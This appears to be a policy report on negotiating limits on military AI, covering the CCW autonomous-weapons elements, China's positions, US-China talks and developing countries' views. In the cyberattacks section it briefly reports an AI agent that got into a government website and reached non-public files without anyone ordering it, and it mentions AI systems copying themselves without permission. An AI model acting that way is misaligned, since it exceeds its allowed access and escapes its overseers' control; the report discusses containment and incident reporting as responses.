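No other candidate for restriction has a text this detailed. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026, after three years of work. The report contains "elements of an instrument", which are non-binding building blocks for a possible treaty.

The elements begin with a definition. An earlier draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), described an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained in the final week that the finished wording classifies a system by what it can do, whatever its designers intended. A drone that can strike on its own therefore counts even if its operators usually approve each strike.

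The chair also classed a weapon as autonomous if soldiers told it to attack any tank it found in an area, because the weapon would choose the tanks. It didn't count as autonomous if it attacked only a particular formation that the soldiers had picked out.

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* recounts an objection even to the word "lethal," on the grounds that killing is an effect of a weapon and not a property of it. In 2025 the chair compromised by keeping the word and adding that a weapon still counts when someone uses it only to injure people or destroy objects.

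Diplomats call the rest of the design a two-tier approach, because it bans some of these weapons and regulates the others.

The agreement would ban AI systems that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought. This law already forbids weapons that soldiers cannot aim at a specific military target and weapons that cause needless suffering. For example, a swarm of drones that cannot tell soldiers from civilians would be illegal to release over a city.

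Every other system that meets the definition is regulated. People must have enough control and judgment over its use to comply with the law, and they must be able to understand how it will be used and what effects to expect. Armies must reduce risks throughout the weapon's life. States must review the legality of new weapons and be able to hold people responsible. A drone that hunts radar transmitters over an empty stretch of sea could be lawful under these conditions.

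The negotiators reached consensus partly by deleting what they could not agree on. On 3 September the chair dropped a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing among other things. The chair explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened states' existing duties. Human Rights Watch (2026) listed further cuts and named Russia and the United States among the countries that insisted on changes. The final version no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, or whether a system is predictable, reliable and explainable. It also refers only to humanitarian law, whereas earlier wording covered all international law, including human rights.

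Governments that accepted the same text disagree about what it means. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is a transcript of a preparatory meeting held days after they accepted it. At the meeting, Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for new bans and wanted each state to decide what form human control takes. Turkey had already stated on record that "must" in the text only restates each state's existing duties, that human control need not be constant or direct, and that the work should not lead to a binding treaty. Austria found the result well below its expectations but wanted to start negotiating a treaty from it, and 76 states had by then backed negotiations. China welcomed the report and asked for a next step that every party could accept.

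If the Turkish reading prevails, a country would have to change almost nothing when it joined, because the ban covers weapons that were already illegal. The main gain is the definition, since without one negotiators could not say which weapons any later rule applied to.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and allowing the others to strike only objects that are military by nature. A tank is military by nature, but a bridge becomes a military target only when an army uses it. These rules would do more than the present elements, but they would attract fewer of the countries that matter because they would outlaw weapons that armies want. In August 2026 a Russian drone killed three Ukrainians, apparently without a human deciding on the attack. Under the present elements, the legality of such an attack depends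 on whom the drone was attacking and how much control its operators had, whereas the ICRC's proposal would make any autonomous drone sent to target people illegal.

### AI-aided biological weapons

Amodei chose this example because nobody defends it, which is mostly true. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has 189 parties according to The Washington Times (2025), already bans biological weapons whether or not a state uses AI to make them. It also requires parties to prevent anyone on their territory from making them.

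A new ban would therefore add little if it only repeated that rule for AI, but it could add a duty to control the models. Governments could require companies to test whether a model gives useful help to someone making a weapon, to block that help, and to keep models that fail the test from public release. This would immediately change what companies do, but it needs the common tests that the United States may see as global governance.

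The rule is also hard to word because medicine uses the same knowledge. Vaccine researchers ask AI models how viruses spread, and a rule against all such answers would stop their work. The convention handles this problem by allowing work on dangerous microbes in types and quantities that peaceful purposes justify. A company can rarely tell why someone asks a chatbot a question, so a rule for AI would probably have to list the kinds of help it bans, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. Attackers would then learn from the published list where to look.

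Trump promised at the UN in September 2025 that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system (Fluegel 2025). This promise may be the best opening with Washington. The Trench pointed out that the announcement lacked detail, but it does show that the administration will consider international checks on biological weapons, which is more than the administration has said about AI.

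### Cyberattacks on vital services

In 2015 the UN's members endorsed a voluntary norm that states should not intentionally damage other countries' critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. The norm doesn't mention AI, but it applies whatever tools the attacker uses. Its main gaps are that it forbids only damage that breaks international law, which can allow attacks on military targets in wartime, and that each country decides which of its services are critical. Russia has proposed a binding treaty on security in cyberspace, while the United States and its allies prefer voluntary norms and argue that existing law is enough.

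An AI version would face the same dispute and a new difficulty, because a promise by states not to attack would not cover agents that act without a state's orders. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and reached non-public files. No state had ordered it. A rule that developers must contain their agents and report any that escape would cover such cases. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face wanted companies to share the agent's full activity record after an incident. Companies may resist, since such records can reveal how their systems work.

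Incident reporting is a better place to start than a new ban, because countries would not have to give up any weapons and the United States and China have already discussed such reporting.

### Misuse by armed groups

France put the threats of AI on the UN Security Council's agenda, including the danger that AI would spread autonomous weapons, according to ABC Color's *El Consejo de Seguridad debatirá hoy las amenazas de la IA* (2026). Few governments would oppose preventing terrorists and criminals from misusing AI. China's 2023 initiative on AI governance called for joint action against such misuse, and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked the G20 in 2025 for a ban on using AI in crime and terrorism.

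In 2004 the UN Security Council ordered all states to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. The order, Resolution 1540, binds every UN member, and some developing countries complained at the time that the Council's 15 members were legislating for the world. A similar resolution on AI would be the quickest way to create a binding rule, if none of the five permanent members vetoed it.

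States start to disagree when they have to specify what they must withhold. They can control weapons at the border. Armenia regretted that the CCW elements left out the transfer of autonomous weapons and their diversion to unauthorised users. AI models are harder to control, because anyone can copy a model that its developer has published for download. China's ambassador and Delangue spoke in favour of open-source AI at the Council meeting, so China, which the agreement cannot do without, would oppose a rule against publishing powerful models.

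### The call for red lines by the end of 2026

A year before the Council meeting, a campaign had sought several of these bans at once. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa announced at the UN in September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits AI must never cross, with strong enforcement. More than 200 public figures signed it, including Nobel laureates, former political leaders and staff of the leading AI companies.

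The call left governments to choose the limits, but its examples included AI control of nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons, help in making weapons of mass destruction, mass surveillance, social scoring (rating citizens by their behaviour) and AI systems that copy themselves without permission. Covering so many uses attracted many signatures but made the call harder for governments to accept. A government that would readily ban AI-made pathogens may refuse to limit how its own police use AI.

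With less than four weeks left, governments have not met the deadline. The CCW elements are the most detailed result on any of the examples, but they are neither binding nor enforceable. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November, committed its supporters to work towards a common framework for testing advanced models. Seven companies took part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, and the developers promised to disclose known risks and build in ways of interrupting their models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. It's hard to say how much the red lines campaign contributed to this, because the accidents of summer 2026 gave governments a stronger reason to act.

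### Where the main countries stand

The positions below come from votes, joint statements and speeches up to December 2026. Blank cells mark cases with no known public position. For biological weapons, the table covers only government statements about AI, because all four countries and nearly all developing countries already belong to the Biological Weapons Convention.

| Restriction | United States | China | Russia | India | Most developing countries |
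|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | Agrees in principle; voted against the 2025 resolution | Agreed with the United States in 2024 | Voted against the 2025 resolution | | Voted for the 2025 resolution |
| Autonomous weapons | Accepted the CCW elements after weakening them; voted against the 2025 resolution | Accepted the elements; wants further rules by consensus | Accepted the elements after weakening them; sees no need for new bans | Accepted the elements; has called a treaty premature | Want to negotiate a treaty |
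| AI-aided biological weapons | Promised in 2025 to help enforce the convention using AI | | | | |
| Cyberattacks on vital services | Accepts the voluntary norm; opposes a new treaty | Accepts the voluntary norm | Accepts the voluntary norm; wants a treaty | Accepts the voluntary norm | Accept the voluntary norm |
| Misuse by armed groups | | Wants joint action against it | | Wants a ban on AI in crime and terrorism | Backed a 2025 resolution that warns of autonomous weapons spreading to such groups |

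## Getting China to agree: its record on military AI and its conditions

China has nuclear weapons, exports armed drones and builds some of the world's most advanced AI models, so its position matters for any restriction negotiators might choose. It does not oppose an agreement in principle, and has called for rules on military AI in a series of papers since 2018. It has also reached several understandings with the United States since 2024. It is less clear how much China would have to change if its own proposals became law.

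### Five features that few weapons have

On 13 April 2018, China told the CCW group on autonomous weapons that it wanted to negotiate a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons. Campaigners who followed the talks reported that China meant a ban only on their use, which would still let armies develop and build them. CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) noted that on the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

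The two announcements conflict less than they seem to. A few days earlier, China had given the group a working paper that defined lethal autonomous weapons by five features, and a drone swarm could lack some of them. Lawfare, a website on national security law, noted that China did not endorse a new binding agreement in that paper.

In 2018, China had used the five features to define which weapons the talks were about. Its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) instead used them to define the "unacceptable" weapons that countries might ban, and specified that such a weapon has all five.

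A hypothetical small drone carries explosives and circles over an area for half an hour. It compares its camera images with stored images of tanks and dives at the first match. Its operator does not approve the strike beforehand but can call the drone off by radio. The table compares this drone with an ordinary landmine.

| Feature, as China describes it | Drone that hunts tanks | Landmine |
|---|---|---|
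| Lethality: enough explosive to kill | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy: no human intervention or control during the whole task | Yes, if the task begins after launch | Yes |
| Impossible to terminate: nobody can stop it once it has started | No, the operator can call it off | Yes, except for types that switch themselves off |
| Indiscriminate: kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, it looks for tanks | Yes |
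| Evolution: learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expected | No, its software is fixed | No |

The drone has two of the five features. The landmine, which contains no AI at all, has four.

If an enemy jams the drone's radio, nobody can call it off. It then has three of the five features that China's ban requires, so the ban would still not cover it. A weapon with all five would kill indiscriminately, could not be called off, and would change its behaviour in ways its owners did not foresee. Hardly any commander would want one, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate weapons, so a country that joined this ban would give up nothing.

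China defends the narrow category by arguing that general bans could weaken countries' legitimate defence and their right to use the technology peacefully. That is a fair objection to banning every weapon with some autonomy, but it does not justify requiring a weapon to have all five features to fall into the category, when one of them, such as being impossible to stop, is alarming enough by itself.

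China's other category, the "acceptable" weapon, is more useful for drafting an agreement. Such a weapon may be highly autonomous, but it must always remain under human control, people must be able to suspend it at any time, and it must comply with the laws of war. People cannot suspend the jammed drone, so it is neither acceptable nor unacceptable, and China did not explain which rules should apply to it. Read strictly, the suspension requirement would exclude many of the uses armies want autonomy for, since a main reason to let a drone finish its attack alone is that the enemy has cut its link. But China wants each country to choose its own measures for acceptable weapons, and it proposed only exchanges between countries, such as case studies and workshops.

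For the ban itself, China suggested copying the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. That protocol bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not their development or manufacture. It still had some effect on China. A Chinese company was marketing such a laser, the ZM-87, when countries adopted the protocol, and reportedly stopped making it around 2000.

### What the other papers commit China to

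None of these papers is legally binding, even on China. In most of them, China addresses "countries" or "major countries" in general and includes itself only by implication.

China's broadest statement on military AI is its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). China asked countries not to seek "absolute military advantage", to restrain their research on AI and to avoid using the technology before it is ready. It also wanted a universal international regime for military AI. Most of this is too vague to check. The most concrete demand was that weapons be under human control and that countries try to ensure people can suspend them at any time.

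In 2022, China made it a condition that humans be able to suspend an autonomous weapon. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), which China submitted to the UN in April, kept human control but left out suspension, as did a Chinese white paper on arms control that November. The omission may not signal a change in policy, because both texts discuss weapons only briefly, or it may reflect what armies have learned about jamming in Ukraine. Negotiators should ask China whether it still requires suspension.

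In the April 2025 submission, China also proposed testing AI systems according to their level of risk, although each country would write its own laws. As of July 2026, the submission was still the newest paper devoted to military AI on the ministry's *Artificial Intelligence Issues* page.

China gave its conditions for a treaty in the *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025). China supports negotiating a binding instrument on autonomous weapons "when the conditions are mature", and wants countries to agree first on a working description of the weapons and on the scope of the rules. In a paper submitted a month later, China (2025) repeated that the CCW, which decides by consensus, is the most appropriate forum.

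Countries have since met much of the first condition, because China accepted the definition of an autonomous weapon in the CCW elements of September 2026. That text is non-binding, but its definition is much wider than China's own, since it does not require a weapon to be impossible to stop, indiscriminate or able to learn. A negotiator can fairly ask what else has to mature, but China alone judges when the conditions are right and can answer that they are not.

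The November 2025 white paper from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs promises that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race", but the same sentence says China is modernising its forces with AI in line with military trends around the world. Nobody could show that China had broken this promise, because China could present as modernisation any weapon that other armies also build.

China has supported much stronger controls on other weapons. It wants a legally binding protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention with an effective system of verification. The United States refused to continue negotiating such a protocol in 2001. By its own count, China had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, more than any other party, including 508 at civilian industrial sites. It will evidently let foreign inspectors into its factories when a treaty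 covers everyone and China values the result, but it has made no comparable offer for military AI.

### What Beijing and Washington have agreed

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and announced no agreement. The United States wanted China to promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground on Military Use* (2024) argued that this was a poor bargaining offer because the United States had already made the same promise on its own, so China would have gained nothing new in return.

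China still agreed that November, when presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Xi may have accepted because China gave up nothing by agreeing, since no one has shown that Beijing planned to let a machine decide. The 2024 statement does not cover the advice and warnings that a leader receives before deciding. It would not apply, for example, to the false intelligence report written by AI that, according to War on the Rocks (2026), nearly "started a war" between the two countries in spring 2026, during the American operation against Iran.

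During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the two sides in trade talks, held the first session in September.

Trump and Xi then met in Washington on 24 September, and each government published its own summary. The White House summary listed a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet again by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House also reported that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of AI, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. The Chinese summary kept the term AI and referred to continuing the dialogue, jointly preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control.

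The two governments differed less over the channel than their readouts suggest, because China's commerce ministry confirmed it four days later. The ministry's statement, which appeared in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, also confirmed a session before the end of November. But neither government has announced the arrangements the channel needs. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how bad an incident must be before one notifies the other. He gave the example of an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country as a likely trigger.

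The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent described the result on television the next day. In a single interview the agreement took three forms:

- "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes," Bessent said, using the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence.
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

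Taken literally, the first version would cover every drone strike. The second excludes small strikes. The third covers only the start of an operation, so a general who approved an offensive with ten thousand drones would satisfy it, even if each drone then chose its own targets. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* carried all three versions and reported that Bessent counted the agreement among the major achievements of Trump's trip.

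The Chinese foreign ministry was more cautious. Its report, as summarised by the Czech site Volný, described the two countries preventing the security risks of AI and keeping the technology under human control, but named no limits on military systems. China could therefore deny that it had agreed to any of Bessent's three versions without contradicting its own report. The November 2024 statement is more reliable evidence of what China accepts, because both governments used the same words.

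Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, also jointly declared in Shenzhen that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reported no mention of AI in the declaration.

The dialogue session due by the end of November does not appear to have taken place, as neither government seems to have announced one by 5 December. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the Shenzhen meeting as the session, since Bessent had promised that meeting would advance the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

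### What the Chinese military is building

The Chinese armed forces have made what they call "intelligentised" warfare an official goal and want to speed up the shift to it by 2027. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Stokes (2024) described AI as central to China's plans for military power. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the armed forces draw on civilian AI. The European Leadership Network (2023) described China as becoming a world leader in commercial uses of AI. An agreement on military AI would therefore have to cover Chinese companies and universities as well as the armed forces.

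At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, China showed armed ground robots, large underwater drones and uncrewed combat aircraft. Observers could not tell from the parade whether these machines choose their own targets. There is slightly more evidence about exports. In 2019 the American defence secretary, Mark Esper, said Chinese manufacturers were selling drones advertised as capable of full autonomy, including lethal strikes. The manufacturers may have exaggerated, but China has not publicly named any weapon that it gave up because of its own papers.

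The nuclear programme is more worrying. The Pentagon's annual reports describe China as moving towards "early-warning counterstrike", a posture in which it would fire its missiles after detecting an attack but before the warheads land. Its leader would have only minutes to decide, which makes fast software for reading sensor data more attractive. China could adopt both the posture and the software without breaking the 2024 statement, as long as a person gave the order to fire.

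One domestic reason to believe China's talk of human control is that the Communist Party guards its command of the army closely, and a weapon that acted on its own would threaten that command. War on the Rocks also notes China's worry that AI could endanger the party's security. These concerns give China a reason to keep a promise that commanders must be able to control their weapons, but much less reason to keep a promise to protect people on the other side.

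Outsiders also know less about the Chinese military's internal rules than about the American military's. The United States has had a public directive on autonomy in weapons since 2012, and China has no known public equivalent. The American directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, though that phrase is vague and the directive doesn't ban any weapon outright.

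### Chip controls and other obstacles

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips for training and running AI. China was already objecting to limits on technology in 2021, when it called on countries to remove "man-made barriers" in science and technology, and the 2025 white paper opposes overextending the idea of national security. When a reporter asked in December 2025 whether China would buy certain American AI chips, a foreign ministry spokesperson said Washington should take "concrete actions" to keep supply chains stable, according to Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025).

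Chinese companies could get around the controls by renting computing power from data centres abroad that could buy the chips legally. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to close this loophole with a rule restricting the chips that such centres use to serve Chinese customers. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI dialogue, also runs the Treasury, so he helped to tighten the controls that China most resents.

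Bessent replied that the promise on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". He argued that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already used in cyberattacks. He added that China could still buy the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, but had ordered few while building its own chips, and was probably many years behind.

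The record partly supports Bessent. China accepted the 2024 statement two years after the chip controls began, and it met Trump in Shenzhen in the same week as the new rule. The controls have not stopped China from making political promises about human control, and China has not publicly made lifting the controls a condition for an agreement on autonomous weapons.

They are likely to matter much more for limits on AI models themselves. A country that thinks its rival is trying to keep it behind will probably see a cap on models as part of the same effort, and Trump has said that the United States is ahead and intends to win. China would also object to inspections, because anyone who counted the chips in a Chinese data centre would learn how many China had smuggled and how good its own had become. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel covered by VOA that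 China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. That belief gives China a reason to refuse any limit now.

Chips are not the only difficulty. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing, who took part in unofficial talks with American experts, blamed the wider strategic rivalry for blocking genuine dialogue.

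China and the United States also lack a common vocabulary. In 2025, Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* noted that Chinese experts had begun to define "meaningful human control", while American experts did not use the term. Teams from Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, had settled for two lists of definitions, one for each country, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*.

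China also has a condition about the forum. When a reporter asked in September 2026 whether the dialogue with Washington would be a sufficient framework for governing AI, the foreign ministry said China welcomed talks based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" but wanted the UN to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Yang reported that at the Tsinghua event where Robin Geiss proposed a moratorium, Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, argued that China and the United States should lead the rule-making and not wait for Europe. A two-country deal that leaves the UN out would therefore go against China's stated policy, though perhaps not against the views of all its strategists.

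### The proposal by American and Chinese experts

American and Chinese experts have met since 2019 in track-two dialogues, in which scholars and former officials test ideas that governments cannot yet discuss. *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (The News International, September 2026) described recommendations from such talks. Many of the details came from Jiang, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai.

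The experts proposed four things:

- AI must never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons.
- AI must never attack nuclear command, control and communications systems autonomously.
- The two governments should have a dedicated hotline for AI-related military and cyber incidents.
- They should agree on one definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the same phrase for different amounts of machine autonomy.

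Jiang also wanted protection for energy, finance and healthcare systems. To explain the need for a hotline, Jiang described a case in which one country's defensive AI automatically responds to suspicious activity on its networks, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what happened.

The first proposal repeats the 2024 statement in firmer words, and the fourth would have settled which of Bessent's versions the presidents meant. The second adds the most. Each country would make a promise about how it treats the other's nuclear forces, so neither would have to describe its own warning systems. Having to describe them is probably part of why nuclear powers voted against the UN resolution. A breach would also show up in the victim's networks. The weak point is the word "autonomously", because investigators who find an intruder in a nuclear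 command system may be unable to tell whether a person or a machine directed it. A ban on all attacks on these systems would avoid the problem, but both militaries probably want to keep the option of attacking them.

The experts advise their governments but do not speak for them. The same report found that formal adoption was slow and that both governments were wary of anything that might hold back their own technology. It also noted that China handles AI within its arms-control bureaucracy, while several agencies in Washington share responsibility for it.

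### Offers China might accept, and signs of an empty signature

China is most likely to sign an agreement on nuclear weapons, because it would build on a statement that Xi has already accepted. The United States could offer to make that 2024 statement binding and add the ban on autonomous attacks on nuclear command. China may also ask for a mutual promise never to use nuclear weapons first, which it has sought since 1994 and raised again in July 2024. But American allies in Europe and Asia rely on the threat of first use, so linking that promise to the agreement would probably cause both to fail.

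The best opening on autonomous weapons is to use China's own terms with one change. A CCW protocol could ban any weapon with even one of the five worst features China lists, such as being impossible to stop, rather than only weapons with all five. China would find this hard to reject in principle because it has written that people must be able to suspend acceptable weapons at any time. It might still resist because it wants drones that keep working when the enemy jams them. A fallback would be to apply the strictest rule only to weapons aimed at people. In 2022 China asked for the talks to distinguish anti-personnel from anti-equipment weapons, and the Red Cross's proposal makes a similar distinction.

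A verified protocol on biological weapons might attract China more than either. China already calls for one, and negotiators could add a duty to test AI models for dangerous biological advice. The United States would probably be the reluctant party, although Trump's 2025 promise to help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with AI gives Washington a way to agree.

China would value chips most, but the United States has little useful to offer. Permission to buy the H200 is worth less now that Chinese companies order so few, and Washington has just restricted access to the best chips and to rented computing power. The United States could more easily accept a clause that protects peaceful uses of AI, like the one on nuclear energy in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Such a clause would address a demand China has made since 2021 without obliging the United States to sell any specific product.

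A Chinese signature could still change very little. A negotiator should be suspicious in the following cases, most of which would also count against an American signature:

- The ban covers only weapons with all five features, or only the use of weapons and not their development.
- The Chinese and English versions differ on anything military, as the Shenzhen readouts did. Treaties normally avoid this by giving an agreed text in each language equal force.
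- Nobody from the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, takes part in the talks. He Lifeng and Bessent are economic officials, and neither can give orders to an army.
- China publishes no instructions to its own forces after signing, so its officers have no new rule to follow.
- China keeps the right to suspend the arrangement over unrelated disputes. It cut off several military talks after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan in August 2022, and suspended talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 over American weapons sales to the island. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, its defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon, which is the kind of moment an AI hotline would exist for.

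## Getting developing countries to agree: what they want and how they take part

An agreement on AI and biological weapons needs nearly every developing country to join, while one on AI and nuclear launch needs only three of them. Developing countries also disagree with each other, so no single offer will persuade them all.

### Most want a treaty on autonomous weapons

By August 2026, 130 countries, most of them developing, had called for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). Stop Killer Robots campaigns for such a treaty, but its count is consistent with the large majorities in General Assembly votes on the issue.

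Whole regions have taken this position together. In February 2023, governments from nearly all of Latin America and the Caribbean met in Belén, Costa Rica, and called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument with bans and regulations. West African governments made a similar call in Freetown, Sierra Leone, in April 2024. At the CCW talks of March 2026, the number of countries ready to negotiate from the draft text rose from just over 40 to over 70 within a week. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that a group of African states had joined the call. A negotiator who persuades a regional group can evidently gain the support of many countries at once.

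The exceptions are mostly countries that make armed drones or depend on them. When the First Committee voted on its first resolution about autonomous weapons in November 2023, India, Mali and Niger opposed it alongside Russia and Belarus. Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates abstained. Iran and the Emirates build armed drones, and Mali was using Turkish ones against insurgents. Before the West African bloc met in Freetown, Mali and Niger had announced that they were leaving it, so its call did not include them.

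A country can own armed drones and still want a ban on autonomous weapons. Pakistan has bought armed drones from China and Turkey, and it fought India with drones in May 2025. But it was the first country to call for a ban, in 2013, and it still wants a treaty. India opposes one for now, probably because it spends several times as much on its armed forces as Pakistan does, so a ban would hold it back more.

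Speeches about AI in general are a poor guide to a government's views on weapons. On 22 September 2026, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey asked the General Assembly for a UN convention on AI, although Turkish diplomats had just opposed a binding treaty at the CCW. Turkey is not in the Group of 77, but it sells armed drones to many of the group's members. Regional declarations can also stop reflecting a country's views when its government changes. Javier Milei, Argentina's president since December 2023, promised the same Assembly that his country would "not regulate preemptively" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). He was talking about civilian AI, but a government with that outlook may not feel committed to the region's declaration in Belén.

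### The Security Council debate of 24 November 2026

Latvia, which held the UN Security Council's rotating presidency, called a debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. Representatives of 85 UN members and six international bodies attended, according to VietnamPlus' *Việt Nam kêu gọi phát huy vai trò của công nghệ* (2026). Latvia's ambassador had said beforehand that the Council did not intend to write global rules for AI and that this task belonged to the General Assembly, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*. The debate was not a negotiation, but the speeches show what each government chose to stress.

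UN Secretary-General António Guterres repeated his call for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument. Vietnam's representative asked for meaningful human control, risk assessment, transparency and accountability wherever AI affects the use of force (VietnamPlus' *Vietnam ready to join UN member states in responsible use* (2026)). Countries could put all four into a non-binding text as easily as into a treaty.

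Pakistan's ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, concentrated on nuclear weapons. He said humans must control decisions to use them and AI systems must "never be used to target nuclear command, control and communications systems", according to Anews' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026). His ban on such attacks is broader than the one proposed by American and Chinese experts because it leaves out the troublesome word "autonomously", though investigators would still have to show that the attacker used AI. Pakistan has an obvious interest in the rule because a country with a small arsenal has more to fear from an attack that cuts its leaders off from their missiles.

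India's ambassador, Parvathaneni Harish, agreed that human judgement and oversight are essential, "taking into account the operational context and characteristics of the weapons system". This qualification would let the required amount of control differ between weapons, which is close to what Russia and Turkey want. Free Press Journal's *'AI Must Not Replace Human Judgement'* also quoted him as saying that responsibility for using such weapons must always rest with humans. Harish said India would address the issue within the CCW, where it could block any text it disliked.

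India has called a treaty premature, which leaves national rules and non-binding guidance as the options for now. But it did not join the non-binding declarations from the 2023 and 2024 summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which are held outside the UN.

India would probably accept rules on using autonomous weapons more readily than a ban that took some of them out of its arsenal. Its record on landmines suggests this, since it joined the CCW protocol that restricts how armies use mines but has refused to join the Mine Ban Treaty. It would also want the same rules to bind China and Pakistan. Negotiators could offer India a strong clause on terrorists' misuse of AI. Harish called the misuse of AI by terrorists and other non-state actors "a matter of grave concern", according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026).

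### The fear that safety will become a reason to deny technology

Harish also objected to "technology denial", by which he meant the use of export controls and licences for strategic advantage. Many developing countries share this worry, including some that disagree with India about a treaty.

Renata Dwan told Goldberg that when negotiators discussed AI safety in the Global Digital Compact talks, she found that some governments suspected a repeat of nuclear non-proliferation.

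The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised its members help with peaceful nuclear energy if they gave up nuclear weapons. India never joined, and in 1974 it tested a nuclear device made with the help of foreign supplies meant for peaceful use. The supplier countries then formed a group that tightened the rules on nuclear exports. Countries that had kept their promises faced stricter conditions that they had not voted on, while India was exempted from the group's ban in 2008. High costs and a shortage of trained staff probably kept more countries from nuclear power than the export rules did, but resentment over the rules remains, and AI negotiators will have to deal with it.

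The same suspicion came up at the UN in September 2026. Finland and Norway had just launched an appeal, backed by 22 leaders, for testing advanced models before release and for exploring an international institution. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, said his country took seriously the calls to slow such models, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, told the General Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia."

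Dwan thinks the mood is changing and that more governments now agree they need to discuss safety. Dar's qualified support fits this view better than Shettima's speech does.

How much developing countries worry about losing access to technology depends on what an agreement restricts. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch takes nothing away from countries without nuclear weapons, such as Nigeria. Most developing countries also don't have the autonomous weapons that a ban might cover, although some would like to buy them. Rules on AI models are harder, because countries that cannot afford to train powerful models would lose their cheapest source of them if companies could no longer publish them for anyone to download. Drafters could reduce suspicion of such a rule by applying it only to models that fail a named test, for example on help with making pathogens, and by giving developing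 countries a part in writing the test.

### What governments asked for in the regional consultations

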